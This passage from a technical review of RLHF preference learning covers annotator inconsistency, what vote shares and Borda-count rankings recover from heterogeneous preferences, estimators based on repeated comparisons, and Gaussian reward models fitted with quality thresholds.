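If slips alone caused the mismatches, the 68.0% agreement rate would imply a flip rate of 0.2. Even the strong preferences would imply 0.15, three times the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Both estimates are probably too high. The form allowed "about the same", so someone who moved from a slight preference to indifference counted as a mismatch without switching sides. People could also have really changed their minds in the three days between judgments.

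The sample is small too. With 75 repeats, the 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 78%, and it should be wider because the repeats came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The researchers still relied on this gap to keep only the strong preferences for their reward model, 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one answer. They could instead have given the rest a soft target near 0.5. Because everyone judged their own queries, no two people saw the same comparison, so the study can't measure agreement between people to compare with the 68%.

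Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations don't record a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They distinguish four kinds of response: genuine preferences; non-attitudes, where the person has no opinion but answers anyway; constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever comes to mind; and measurement artifacts, such as those caused by misreading the task.

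Their evidence comes from ratings on a 0–100 scale rather than choices between two answers. In PRISM, people rated AI responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a prompt was. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

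The PRISM figures don't fit together well. The overall rate of inconsistency is 19.9%, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, which is possible only if a minority of annotators or pairs lowers the overall rate. The average difference across all pairs is 23.7 points. If four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by about 59 on average. The true rate of inconsistency could well be higher than reported.

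In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They acknowledge that the 57% share of non-attitudes describes only inconsistent ratings, because they chose these cases for their conflicting ratings. The classification also depends on their own view of which content people could plausibly care about.

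PluriHarms examined seven pairs of prompts and judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those three pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version, which is hard to defend as an opinion. In another supposedly equivalent pair, one prompt asks which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the other asks where its chief executive went to college. Someone could reasonably find the second prompt more intrusive because it asks about one named person's background.

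These results apply only indirectly to pairwise votes. A person who uses the scale erratically may still choose the same answer every time when comparing two side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences, and that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, treating this as a weak preference can be defensible. Their objection concerns answers that have no preference behind them or that depend on wording or order.

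They also find that consistent annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction instead of averaging out. The limits of the scale could also explain the result, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 can't be as inconsistent as someone who uses the middle of the scale. Filtering for consistency might then remove annotators with moderate views along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

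### Disagreement as taste, disagreement as noise

Zhang and colleagues, who attributed most disagreements to individual taste, also trained Llama 3 8B reward models on either the majority label or every annotator's label. They then tested the models on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. The table gives each model's confidence, measured as the average probability it assigned to whichever answer it scored higher.

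| Held-out comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators declare a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about comparisons where annotators disagreed as about those where they agreed. A language model trained on its scores would learn to satisfy one side of a disagreement as strongly as it learns to give answers everyone prefers. Training on all labels lowered confidence, as expected with log loss, and reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. But confidence fell about as much where annotators agreed as where they disagreed.

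A model that had learned each comparison's vote share would be much more confident where annotators agree than where they disagree. These models identified ties to some extent, which suggests that they could detect when two answers were similar, but they evidently couldn't predict when two different answers would divide people. Keeping all the labels is therefore not enough if the model can't predict from the text which comparisons are divisive.

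Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, treat disagreement as contamination. They use Video-Bench, in which four annotators rate each AI-generated video. They label a video high quality if at least three of the four ratings match and the fourth differs by no more than one point. The rest are low quality, which is 28.8% of videos when the ratings are for how well the video depicts the requested action and 42.9% when they are for quality of motion. The researchers train a scoring model on the high-quality videos and replace the human ratings of the low-quality ones with its scores.

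A reward model trained on the recalibrated data picked the better video in 60.6% of test pairs for action, up from 58.6% with the raw data, and in 71.7% for motion, up from 65.7%. There were only about a hundred test pairs, so the gains amount to two pairs for action and six for motion. With ties excluded, the motion gain falls to one pair and the action gain stays at two. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training data, models trained on agreed ratings scored higher than those trained on unfiltered ones, by 5.0 points for action and 1.0 for motion.

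That last result fits either view, because unanimous ratings vary less whatever the reason. The test also used "high-fidelity" pairs. If that means annotators agreed on them, the test can't measure what the model lost from overwriting the disputed ratings. The case for treating disagreement as noise is stronger for action, where a video either shows someone kicking a ball or doesn't, than for aesthetic qualities. Zhai and colleagues nonetheless regard high-variance ratings in general as unsuitable for training.

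Zhang and colleagues base their position on their own reading of why annotators disagreed, and Zhai and colleagues base theirs on the premise that agreement indicates quality. Both groups collected one judgment per annotator on each item, so neither tested whether the disagreements were mistakes or real differences of opinion. Asking the same annotators to judge the disputed items again would help separate the two. In the running example, if all ten annotators prefer A and 30% of votes are slips, the three who chose B would choose A about 70% of the time when asked again. If those three prefer B, most of them would choose B again.

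## What a vote share says about a population's preferences

Even after a developer has corrected for slips, it is unclear what the remaining votes measure. Suppose seven of ten annotators choose A, none by accident. "People truly prefer A" could mean that a random member of the population is likely to choose A, which is a claim about p*. It could also mean that more people favour A than favour B, or that A has the higher average utility, where utility is a number for how good an answer is for a given person.

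These meanings can conflict even with only two answers. Suppose each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the difference between their own utilities for the two answers. If 60% of people favour A by 0.2 units and 40% favour B by 3, the first group chooses A 55% of the time and the second group 5%. A then gets only 35% of the votes, although most people favour it. The vote share equals the share of people who favour A only if everyone reliably chooses the answer they favour.

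### What the vote share needs to estimate p*

The vote share is a good estimate of p* under five conditions. The annotators must judge the same input in the same context, vote independently, represent the intended population, have stable preferences and answer sincerely. Each condition can fail in ordinary data collection.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but isn't part of the model's input. In half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the answers, but not which instruction the annotators were given. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers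 out of a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The combined figure partly reflects how many labels of each kind the dataset happens to contain.

Votes stop being independent if annotators can see or discuss each other's choices. If the correlation between any two votes is 0.1 and p* = 0.7, the standard error of a ten-vote share rises from 0.145 to 0.20. Adding more annotators lowers the error, but never below 0.145.

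The annotators may also differ from the population the developer has in mind. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

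Reweighting can correct this if the developer has recorded each annotator's income. Suppose A leaves out the grant and B explains it, and half of the intended users have low incomes. Eight of the ten annotators have high incomes, and seven of them choose A. Both low-income annotators choose B. The raw vote share is 0.70, but giving each group half the weight yields

0.5 × 7/8 + 0.5 × 0/2 = 0.44,

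so the estimate now favours B. The correction depends heavily on two people. If one of them had chosen A, the estimate would have been 0.69. And no weighting can represent a group that has no annotators, or correct for a trait that nobody recorded.

If preferences aren't stable, the vote share describes what people preferred when they voted. An annotator might prefer the detailed answer at the start of a shift and the short one after reading fifty others. Averaging the two judgments is reasonable if future users will be in a similar mix of moods, but a developer rarely knows whether they will be.

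Some insincere answers are random clicks by annotators who want to finish quickly. These pull the vote share towards 0.5, as slips do. Annotators may also vote strategically, which becomes worthwhile when the model compares more than two answers.

### Why a majority of votes can go to the worse answer on average

Even if all five conditions hold, p* doesn't determine which answer has the higher average utility. If 70% of people favour A by 2 units and 30% favour B by 6, most people prefer A, but B's average utility is 0.4 units higher.

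| Group | Share of population | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 70% | +2 | 0.881 |
| Favours B | 30% | −6 | 0.002 |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 on average | 0.617 |

The option with more votes can have the lower average utility. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 2 units of utility and 30% prefer B by 6, and each person's chance of voting for A is a logistic function of their utility difference. A gets 62% of the votes, although average utility favours B by 0.4. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, so tripling the strength of a preference from 2 units to 6 only raises the chance of choosing one's favourite from 0.88 to 0.998.

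A reward model trained on these votes learns a margin of 0.48 in favour of A. It would learn the same margin from a population in which everyone favours A by 0.48 units. With one vote per person, the two populations produce identical data, even though the answer with the higher average utility differs between them.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where average utility seems a better guide than vote share. In it, 90% of users slightly prefer one answer, by 0.5 units of utility, while the other 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 units below the alternative. The offensive answer wins 56% of the votes, although its average utility is 0.6 units lower.

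Calculating an average utility requires two assumptions that p* does not. The first is interpersonal comparison, that one unit is worth the same to everyone. The second is that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so a given difference in utility makes everyone equally likely to choose the better answer. A person's votes depend only on the size of their preference relative to the noise in their choices. In the example above, the 30% who almost always choose B might favour it by only 2 units and be three times as consistent. Their votes would be the same, but average utility would be 0.8 higher for A.

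Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make both assumptions explicitly, restricting every utility to the range from 0 to 1 and giving everyone the same noise level. These assumptions are convenient for proofs, but votes alone cannot confirm them.

It's also debatable whether the average is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues argue for it because comparisons reveal only differences in a person's utilities, not their absolute level. A rule for combining people's utilities must therefore give the same ranking when all of one person's utilities rise by the same amount, and under mild conditions only weighted sums do. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

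### With three or more answers, the reward model counts wins

A reward model gives each answer one score, which it uses in every comparison that includes that answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when voters have different preferences, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a version of a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The result holds for unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, with no restriction on the scores.

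This follows from the gradient of the log loss, which for one comparison is proportional to the predicted probability minus the vote share. An answer's score affects all of its comparisons, so at the best fit these differences sum to zero. Each answer's total predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

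This is just the vote share when there are two answers, but with three it can reverse a result. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the users value A at 6, B at 1 and C at 2, and the other half value A at 3, B at 9 and C at 2. B has a higher average utility than A (5 versus 4.5) and narrowly wins the direct vote between them. The table shows the vote shares and the predictions of the best-fitting reward model when every pair gets the same number of votes.

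| Comparison | Vote share | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| A over C | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| B over C | 0.634 | 0.715 |

The model ranks A above B because A does better against C, which is nobody's favourite. Without C in the data, the model would rank B first. No amount of data or model capacity would fix this, because no three scores reproduce these vote shares.

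Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition under which a single set of scores fits. It must be possible to assign each answer to a prompt a positive number h such that, for every pair compared in the data, the odds of A beating B are h(A)/h(B). If all three pairs among A, B and C are compared, the odds of A over C must therefore equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Here the odds of A over B are 0.99 and those of B over C are 1.73, so the odds of A over C would have to be about 1.7, but they are 6.0.

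The condition applies to votes from any source, including a mixed population. It holds if the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two fixed distributions, as when a developer uses one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fail when the preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one. Even when the condition holds, the scores may not be average utilities. A single comparison always meets it, including the one where A gets 62% of the votes but has the lower average utility.

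When the condition fails, training still minimises the KL divergence from the vote probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 131,072 comparisons. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when a perfect fit was possible and 6.6 when it wasn't, although the scores came close to their target in both cases.

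Because of this weighting, the ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Shirali and colleagues tested the size of this effect on 1,519 questions from Pew surveys of US opinion. They estimated each political group's utilities from its answers, then computed Borda rankings for different mixes of options. Changing the mix altered the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These counts are rough because the utilities depend on a model of how people answer surveys, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

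Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if each person's deviation from the average utility behaves like independent noise, drawn separately for each answer from the same reasonably shaped distribution. Random slips in judgment could fit this description, but a stable taste for short answers doesn't, because people who have it deviate in the same direction on every short answer. They also construct a case in which most people favour the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, and the reward model still gets the ranking wrong.

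Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose six of ten annotators rank A above B, four rank B above A, and all ten put C last. If everyone votes honestly on all three pairs, A wins 16 votes, B wins 14 and C wins none. If the four who prefer B falsely vote for C over A, A drops to 12 votes while B keeps its 14, so B comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take this weakness from the literature on voting and report no cases of annotators exploiting it. Exploiting it requires knowing which answers compete and roughly how others will vote, which paid crowdworkers usually don't know. Users who rate a public chatbot over many months, or companies whose own models are being ranked, could more plausibly do it. An annotator gains nothing by voting falsely on one isolated pair of answers, since the false vote only helps the answer they like less.

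### One vote per person is not enough

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility from the same votes if each person votes only once. In their model, a person's chance of choosing A is the logistic function of β times the difference in utility, so a larger β means more consistent choices.

Their proof constructs a population whose votes split evenly between every pair of answers. With β = 5, about a fifth of the people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The rest give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. The minority choose the special answer over any given rival 99% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so it gets half of the votes against each rival. The rivals also tie with each other. The votes therefore don't show which answer is special, even though its average utility is about 0.20 and that of every other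 answer is about 0.08.

A million more people with one vote each would only confirm the 50% shares. With many possible answers, a method that has to guess will almost certainly miss the special one. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the answers the method chooses. In the worst case, no method can guarantee a ratio below

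(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

Standard RLHF can do worse than this. When the penalty keeps the language model close to the original, RLHF's worst-case ratio grows exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It searches for a model whose answers win at least half the votes, on average, against any other model within the same distance of the original. These worst-case results don't indicate how much utility a typical project loses.

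Two votes from each person already contain more information. In the coin-toss population, the special answer's wins are concentrated among people who repeatedly choose it over different rivals. A method that links each person's votes could detect this pattern, but a reward model trained on anonymous rows can't.

### What repeated votes by one person add

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times each person would have to repeat a comparison. They study rankings of AI models, where users compare two models' outputs on a task, but the same mathematics applies to two answers to a prompt. Each person compares the same pair d times on the same task, choosing A independently each time with their own probability p. As in Gölz and colleagues' model, utilities run from 0 to 1 and everyone shares one β, which Aiyer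 and Shao assume is known.

If d were very large, each person's vote share would be almost exactly p, and dividing the log-odds of p by β would give the difference in utility. One could then average these differences over people. With a realistic number of repeats, this approach goes wrong. When someone chooses A every time, the log-odds are infinite. The obvious remedy is to cap every estimate at the largest possible difference, which is 1 in either direction.

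The cutoff biases the estimate. Suppose β = 1 and a person's true difference is 1, so p = 0.73. Chance variation in the votes can push the estimated difference below 1, but the cutoff keeps it from going above 1, so the errors don't cancel. With ten repeats, the estimated difference averages 0.74 instead of 1. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because the average over all of them converges to the wrong value. With d repeats per person, the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d, so separating two answers whose average utilities differ by ε may require a number of repeats proportional to 1/ε².

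Aiyer and Shao's remedy replaces the logarithms with harmonic numbers. Write H_k for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H_0 = 0. If a person chooses A in W of d repeats, the estimate is

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β.

For seven wins in ten with β = 1, this is 2.593 − 1.833 = 0.76, compared with log-odds of 0.85. For ten wins in ten, it is 2.93, while the log-odds are infinite.

The estimate of 0.76 may look worse than 0.85, but its purpose is to be right on average over all the results a person might produce. The true log-odds equal an infinite series,

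ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

and the expected value of the harmonic estimate, multiplied by β, is exactly the first d terms. Only the missing tail causes bias, and the tail shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the case where the cutoff method averaged 0.74, the harmonic estimate averages 0.99, and the true value is 1.

The number of repeats therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The number of people still grows roughly as 1/ε², as in any survey that has to detect small differences.

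Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can improve on the logarithm. The chance of any particular sequence with w wins in d repeats is p^w (1 − p)^(d−w), a polynomial in p of degree d. Two populations whose distributions of p have the same first d moments (the averages of p, p², and so on up to the dth power) therefore give every sequence the same probability. Log-odds aren't a polynomial in p, so their average can still differ between the two populations, even in sign. With d = 1, only the average of p has to match, so the 62% share could come from a divided population or from one where everyone favours A slightly.

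A logarithmic number of repeats can still be large. For fixed β, each extra repeat multiplies the bound on the harmonic estimate's bias by at least the logistic function of β, which is 0.73 at β = 1 but 0.9975 at β = 6. The population with differences of +2 and −6 corresponds to β = 6 on Aiyer and Shao's scale. For that population, the average harmonic estimate wrongly favours A until each person has made the comparison 71 times. The minority's preference is so strong that they almost never choose A, so a few votes from each person can't distinguish a difference of 6 from one of 3. The lower bound does not rule out methods that need far fewer repeats at high β.

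Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods lowers the average number of repeats per person. The term p^k in the series is the chance that A wins the first k repeats in a row, so the method can estimate it directly from opening runs of wins. It stops after a random number of repeats and gives later terms more weight to compensate for the times it stopped early. The maximum number of repeats is still logarithmic, but the average per person stays constant. In one set of simulations with five AI models, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24.

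Those simulations, and others based on votes from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, support the theory under its own assumptions. The cutoff method needed many more repeats on hard cases, while the other methods were much less affected. None of the simulations had real people repeat a comparison. Real data also differ greatly from the design. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average, and nothing suggests that many of those votes were repeats of the same comparison.

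The assumption that repeated judgments are independent is the hardest to accept. Someone who sees the same two answers again may remember the first choice and repeat it. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a person's repeated votes on the same comparison can be perfectly correlated. In that case, the second vote adds no information.

Perfect memory would make the harmonic estimate misleading. If everyone repeats their first vote ten times, each person's estimate is either +2.93 or −2.93. With 62% of people choosing A, the average is +0.69, while the true average is −0.4. Adding repeats moves the average further from the true value, because the method counts consistency as strength of preference.

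Even without memory effects, a person with a mild but settled taste for short answers might choose the short one every time, and the formula would treat that taste as very strong. Waiting a few weeks between repeats reduces the effect of memory, but people may change their minds in that time, which would violate the assumption that preferences are stable. Including pairs of nearly identical answers provides a partial check. If people also repeat their choices on those pairs, strong preferences can't explain all of their consistency elsewhere.

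### What direct alignment can recover

Shirali and colleagues find that direct alignment, the family of methods that includes DPO, has the same difficulty as reward modeling. When DPO is trained on votes from a mixed population, it ranks answers by Borda count, and no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous votes.

They first consider what a developer could do with a little more information, namely pairs of votes known to come from the same person. DPO in effect assumes that the vote share equals the logistic function of the average difference in utility. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of the approximation:

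vote share ≈ σ(D) + ½ σ″(D) V.

Here σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative, D is the average difference in utility, and V is the variance of that difference across people. Anonymous votes aren't enough to estimate V, at least with the usual methods. Paired votes are, because they show how much more often two votes from the same person agree than two votes from different people.

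The correction is only approximate. For the population with differences of +2 and −6, D is −0.4 and V is 13.4. The uncorrected formula gives a vote share of 0.40 and the corrected one gives 0.72, while the actual share is 0.62. The correction is in the right direction but too large, as one might expect when preferences are this far apart. In a small simulation with three types of user, it brought the trained model closer to the one that maximises average utility. As with all repeated judgments, using paired votes has the weakness of assuming that a person's two votes are independent once their utilities are fixed.

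An exact method exists, but it needs much more information. It applies when the developer knows how many types of user there are, the types are equally common, and one person of each type votes on every comparison. Shirali and colleagues' loss keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than for B are e raised to the sum of the types' differences in utility between A and B, and this sum is what the developer wants to know.

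The drawback is that this discards a lot of data. If seven of ten types favour A by 2 units and three favour B by 6, the differences sum to −4, so B wins about 98% of the unanimous votes, which is correct. But all ten types agree only about once in 2.9 million comparisons, and the most likely result, a seven-to-three split, is discarded.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods whose loss depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the trained and original language models give those answers. If there are more than three types, any such loss that is certain to find the right model with enough data must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

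The unanimous-only loss was tested by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, with simulated votes from three types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average ranking rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for directly trained language models. But the simulation drew new votes on each comparison until all three types agreed, so the method never ran short of data. A project that pays for its votes would also have to pay for the discarded ones.

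They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the average to relabel the comparisons before direct training. This uses every vote, including those on divided comparisons. But the developer has to know each annotator's type and collect enough votes from each type, and the averaging still assumes that a one-point difference in score means the same to every type.

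## Reward models that represent disagreement

When ten annotators split five to five between two answers, a reward model with one score per answer learns to score them equally, whether the annotators are indifferent or sharply divided. Indifferent users will accept either answer, but if users are sharply divided, either one will disappoint half of them. Some researchers have therefore designed reward models that can represent disagreement, either by giving each answer a mean and a spread or by replacing the single reward function with several.

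### What one score per answer cannot express

Scores also make the prediction for one pair depend on the others. Suppose A gets 70% of the votes against B, and B gets 70% against C. Each score margin is 0.847, and the margin between A and C must be their sum, 1.695, so the model predicts that A gets 84.5% of the votes against C. Real votes can differ from this prediction even if each person's ranking is consistent. Anyone who prefers C to A must also prefer B to A or C to B. Each of those groups is 30% of voters, so at most 60% prefer C to A, and A's share against C could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

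Votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% of the votes. No set of three scores can reproduce these vote shares. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its average log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for predicting the vote shares exactly.

A reward model that gives each answer a single score also mispredicts how people choose among three answers when two are nearly identical. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 1960 example about buses. Half of the population prefers red buses to blue ones, and people are evenly split between the red buses of two companies. All three buses get the same score, so the model predicts that a third of people will choose the blue bus when all three are on offer. Half would actually choose it, because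 the second red bus only takes passengers from the first. The same error would occur with two nearly identical long answers and one short answer.

### A mean and a spread for each answer

A Gaussian reward model gives each answer two numbers, a mean r and a spread s. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the answer that makes the better impression wins, but people's impressions of an answer now follow a bell curve with that answer's own mean and standard deviation. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. The chance of choosing A is

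P(annotator chooses A) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts 0.92 for A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 0.64. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the Gaussian model can keep the gap in quality and attribute the closer vote to disagreement. A seven-to-three vote fits a gap of 0.37 with spreads of 0.5 and also a gap of 1.48 with spreads of 2.

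Because the Gaussian model gives each response its own spread, two comparisons don't determine the third. If A gets 70% against B and B gets 70% against C, the model can predict anything from just over 70% to nearly 100% for A against C. The prediction is highest when B is divisive and A and C aren't.

It still can't represent a cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always gets more than half of the predicted votes. For the same reason, it doesn't solve the earlier problem, where a majority mildly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers B. The mean of a bell curve is also its median, so the answer that wins the vote always gets the higher mean, even when its average utility is lower.

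### Why votes cannot fix the scale

A gap of 1 with spreads of 0.5 gives a predicted vote share of 0.92, and so does a gap of 4 with spreads of 2. Fang and colleagues state the general result that multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number leaves all predicted vote shares unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. In the Bradley–Terry model, only adding a constant leaves the predictions unchanged, because the size of the noise is fixed.

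The unknown constant can also differ between prompts. People compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own multiplier without changing any prediction. *ResponseRank* notes a similar limit for ordinary scores, which are comparable only between answers connected by similar training comparisons. A spread of 2 on one prompt and 0.5 on another therefore doesn't show that people disagree more about the answers to the first prompt. The network's shared parameters may impose a common scale, but the votes don't guarantee one.

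Most datasets have only two answers per prompt, so a single vote share has to determine two means and two spreads. If the vote splits five to five, the means must be equal, but the spreads can be anything. The vote therefore contains no information about the spread, which is what the developer wanted the Gaussian model for. Votes comparing A with a third answer, C, would help estimate the spreads. Suppose C's mean is 1 below A's and C's spread is 0.5. A then gets 92% of the votes against C if A's spread is 0.5, but only 69% if it is 2.

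The formula also assumes that a person's impressions of A and B are unrelated, but someone who likes one long answer will probably like another. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues let the impressions be correlated. They prove that with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of means, spreads and correlations give the same pairwise vote shares. In the simplest case, all the means are equal, and every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are.

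They propose asking people to pick the best of three answers. With two nearly identical long answers and a short one, every pair splits evenly, but in a three-way choice each long answer gets a quarter of the votes and the short one gets half. If tastes for the three answers were unrelated and equally spread, each would get a third. The share of people who prefer an answer to one rival, minus the share who pick it as the best of three, is the share who rank it above that rival but below the other. For the short answer this is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so nobody ranks it between the two long ones. With unrelated and equally spread tastes, it would be 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or one person in six.

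These ranking frequencies are enough to recover the means, spreads and correlations, except for an overall shift and scale. They can't show whether some people like all the answers more than others do, because that never affects a choice.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result by allowing for two other influences on votes. In its model, the log-odds of a vote equal the difference in reward multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a default lean toward one answer. Any set of rewards can then explain any set of vote shares. For example, a seven-to-three vote for A has log-odds of 0.847. That vote could come from a population that would prefer B by 1 unit on reflection, if attention is 1 and the default lean toward A is 1.847. Collecting more votes of the same kind, using a larger network or adding a Bayesian prior is not enough on its own to show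 which explanation is correct.

### Fixing the scale with two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with rough labels for individual answers. They set a lower quality threshold, τ₁, and a higher one, τ₂, and label each answer by whether it exceeds each of them. This sorts answers into three classes that correspond roughly to bad, normal and good. Under the Gaussian model, an answer exceeds a threshold τ with probability Φ((r − τ)/s). Write z₁ and z₂ for the values of (r − τ)/s at the two thresholds, which follow directly from the two probabilities. Then

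s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. One threshold would not be enough, because an 84% chance of exceeding −1 fits both a mean of 0 with a spread of 1 and a mean of 1 with a spread of 2. The thresholds shouldn't be so close together that their labels are nearly redundant, or so extreme that almost every answer falls on the same side.

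The reward model is a language model with two output layers, one for the mean and one for the variance. Its loss has two parts:

L = L_votes + λ L_thresholds.

L_votes is the log loss against the vote shares, with the Gaussian formula in place of the logistic one. L_thresholds is the log loss on the three quality classes, and λ is its weight, set to 0.1 in the main experiments. Fang and colleagues prove that the error in both the mean and the spread shrinks as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets. The proof assumes that the true functions are smooth and the Gaussian model is correct.

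Public preference datasets rarely have quality labels for single answers, so the researchers obtained them from other models. One was a 3-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. The other two were language models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, which rated each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity. The researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each model's scores.

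This substitution weakens the connection to human disagreement. The theory assumes that the threshold labels and the votes come from the same varying impressions, but each source gives an answer only one score and therefore one fixed pair of labels. For an answer between the thresholds, a network can predict both labels with certainty only if its spread is near zero, however much people disagree about the answer. The learned spread therefore partly measures how hard the judge's score is to predict from the text, although the votes also influence it through the other part of the loss.

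In a simulation that drew the labels from the true distribution, the method recovered both means and spreads. It outperformed the plain Gaussian model even when 40% of the labels were corrupted. The experiments on real data had no true spreads to compare the estimates with.

### Soft labels, majority labels and thresholds compared

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, in which ten reward models supply the votes instead of people. They counted ties as half a vote for each side and discarded every comparison with an even split, such as five votes to five. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, followed by log loss, for reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns show Gaussian models with threshold labels from each source.

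| Training data, model size | Bradley–Terry, soft | Bradley–Terry, majority | Gaussian | Skywork labels | DeepSeek Pro labels | DeepSeek Flash labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7%, 0.73 | 58.6%, 1.13 | 48.1%, 0.73 | 67.0%, 0.63 | 55.6%, 0.67 | 58.6%, 0.68 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2%, 0.60 | 73.5%, 0.58 | 68.7%, 0.72 | 74.9%, 0.59 | 73.5%, 0.60 | 72.7%, 0.61 |
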